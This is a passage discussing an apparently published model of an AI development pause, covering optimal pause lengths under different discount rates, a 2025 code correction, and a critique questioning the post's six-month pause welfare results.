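In a further calculation, the planner chooses the length of the pause while the risk falls at a rate of 10% a year. In one case, the best pause is five years, and a lower discount rate lengthens it to 13 years. According to an August 2025 update, the code for these results missed some of the best solutions, and a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

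The six-month results may have a similar problem. In the model as the post describes it, with a curvature of 2, the pause breaks even if it cuts yearly risk from 1% to about 0.965% at a 4% discount rate, or to about 0.98% at a 2% rate. Both of the post's assumed cuts are larger, yet it reports that the pause lowers welfare when curvature is high. The discrepancy could come from a coding error or from a detail missing from the description. Anyone citing the post against a six-month pause should rerun those figures first.
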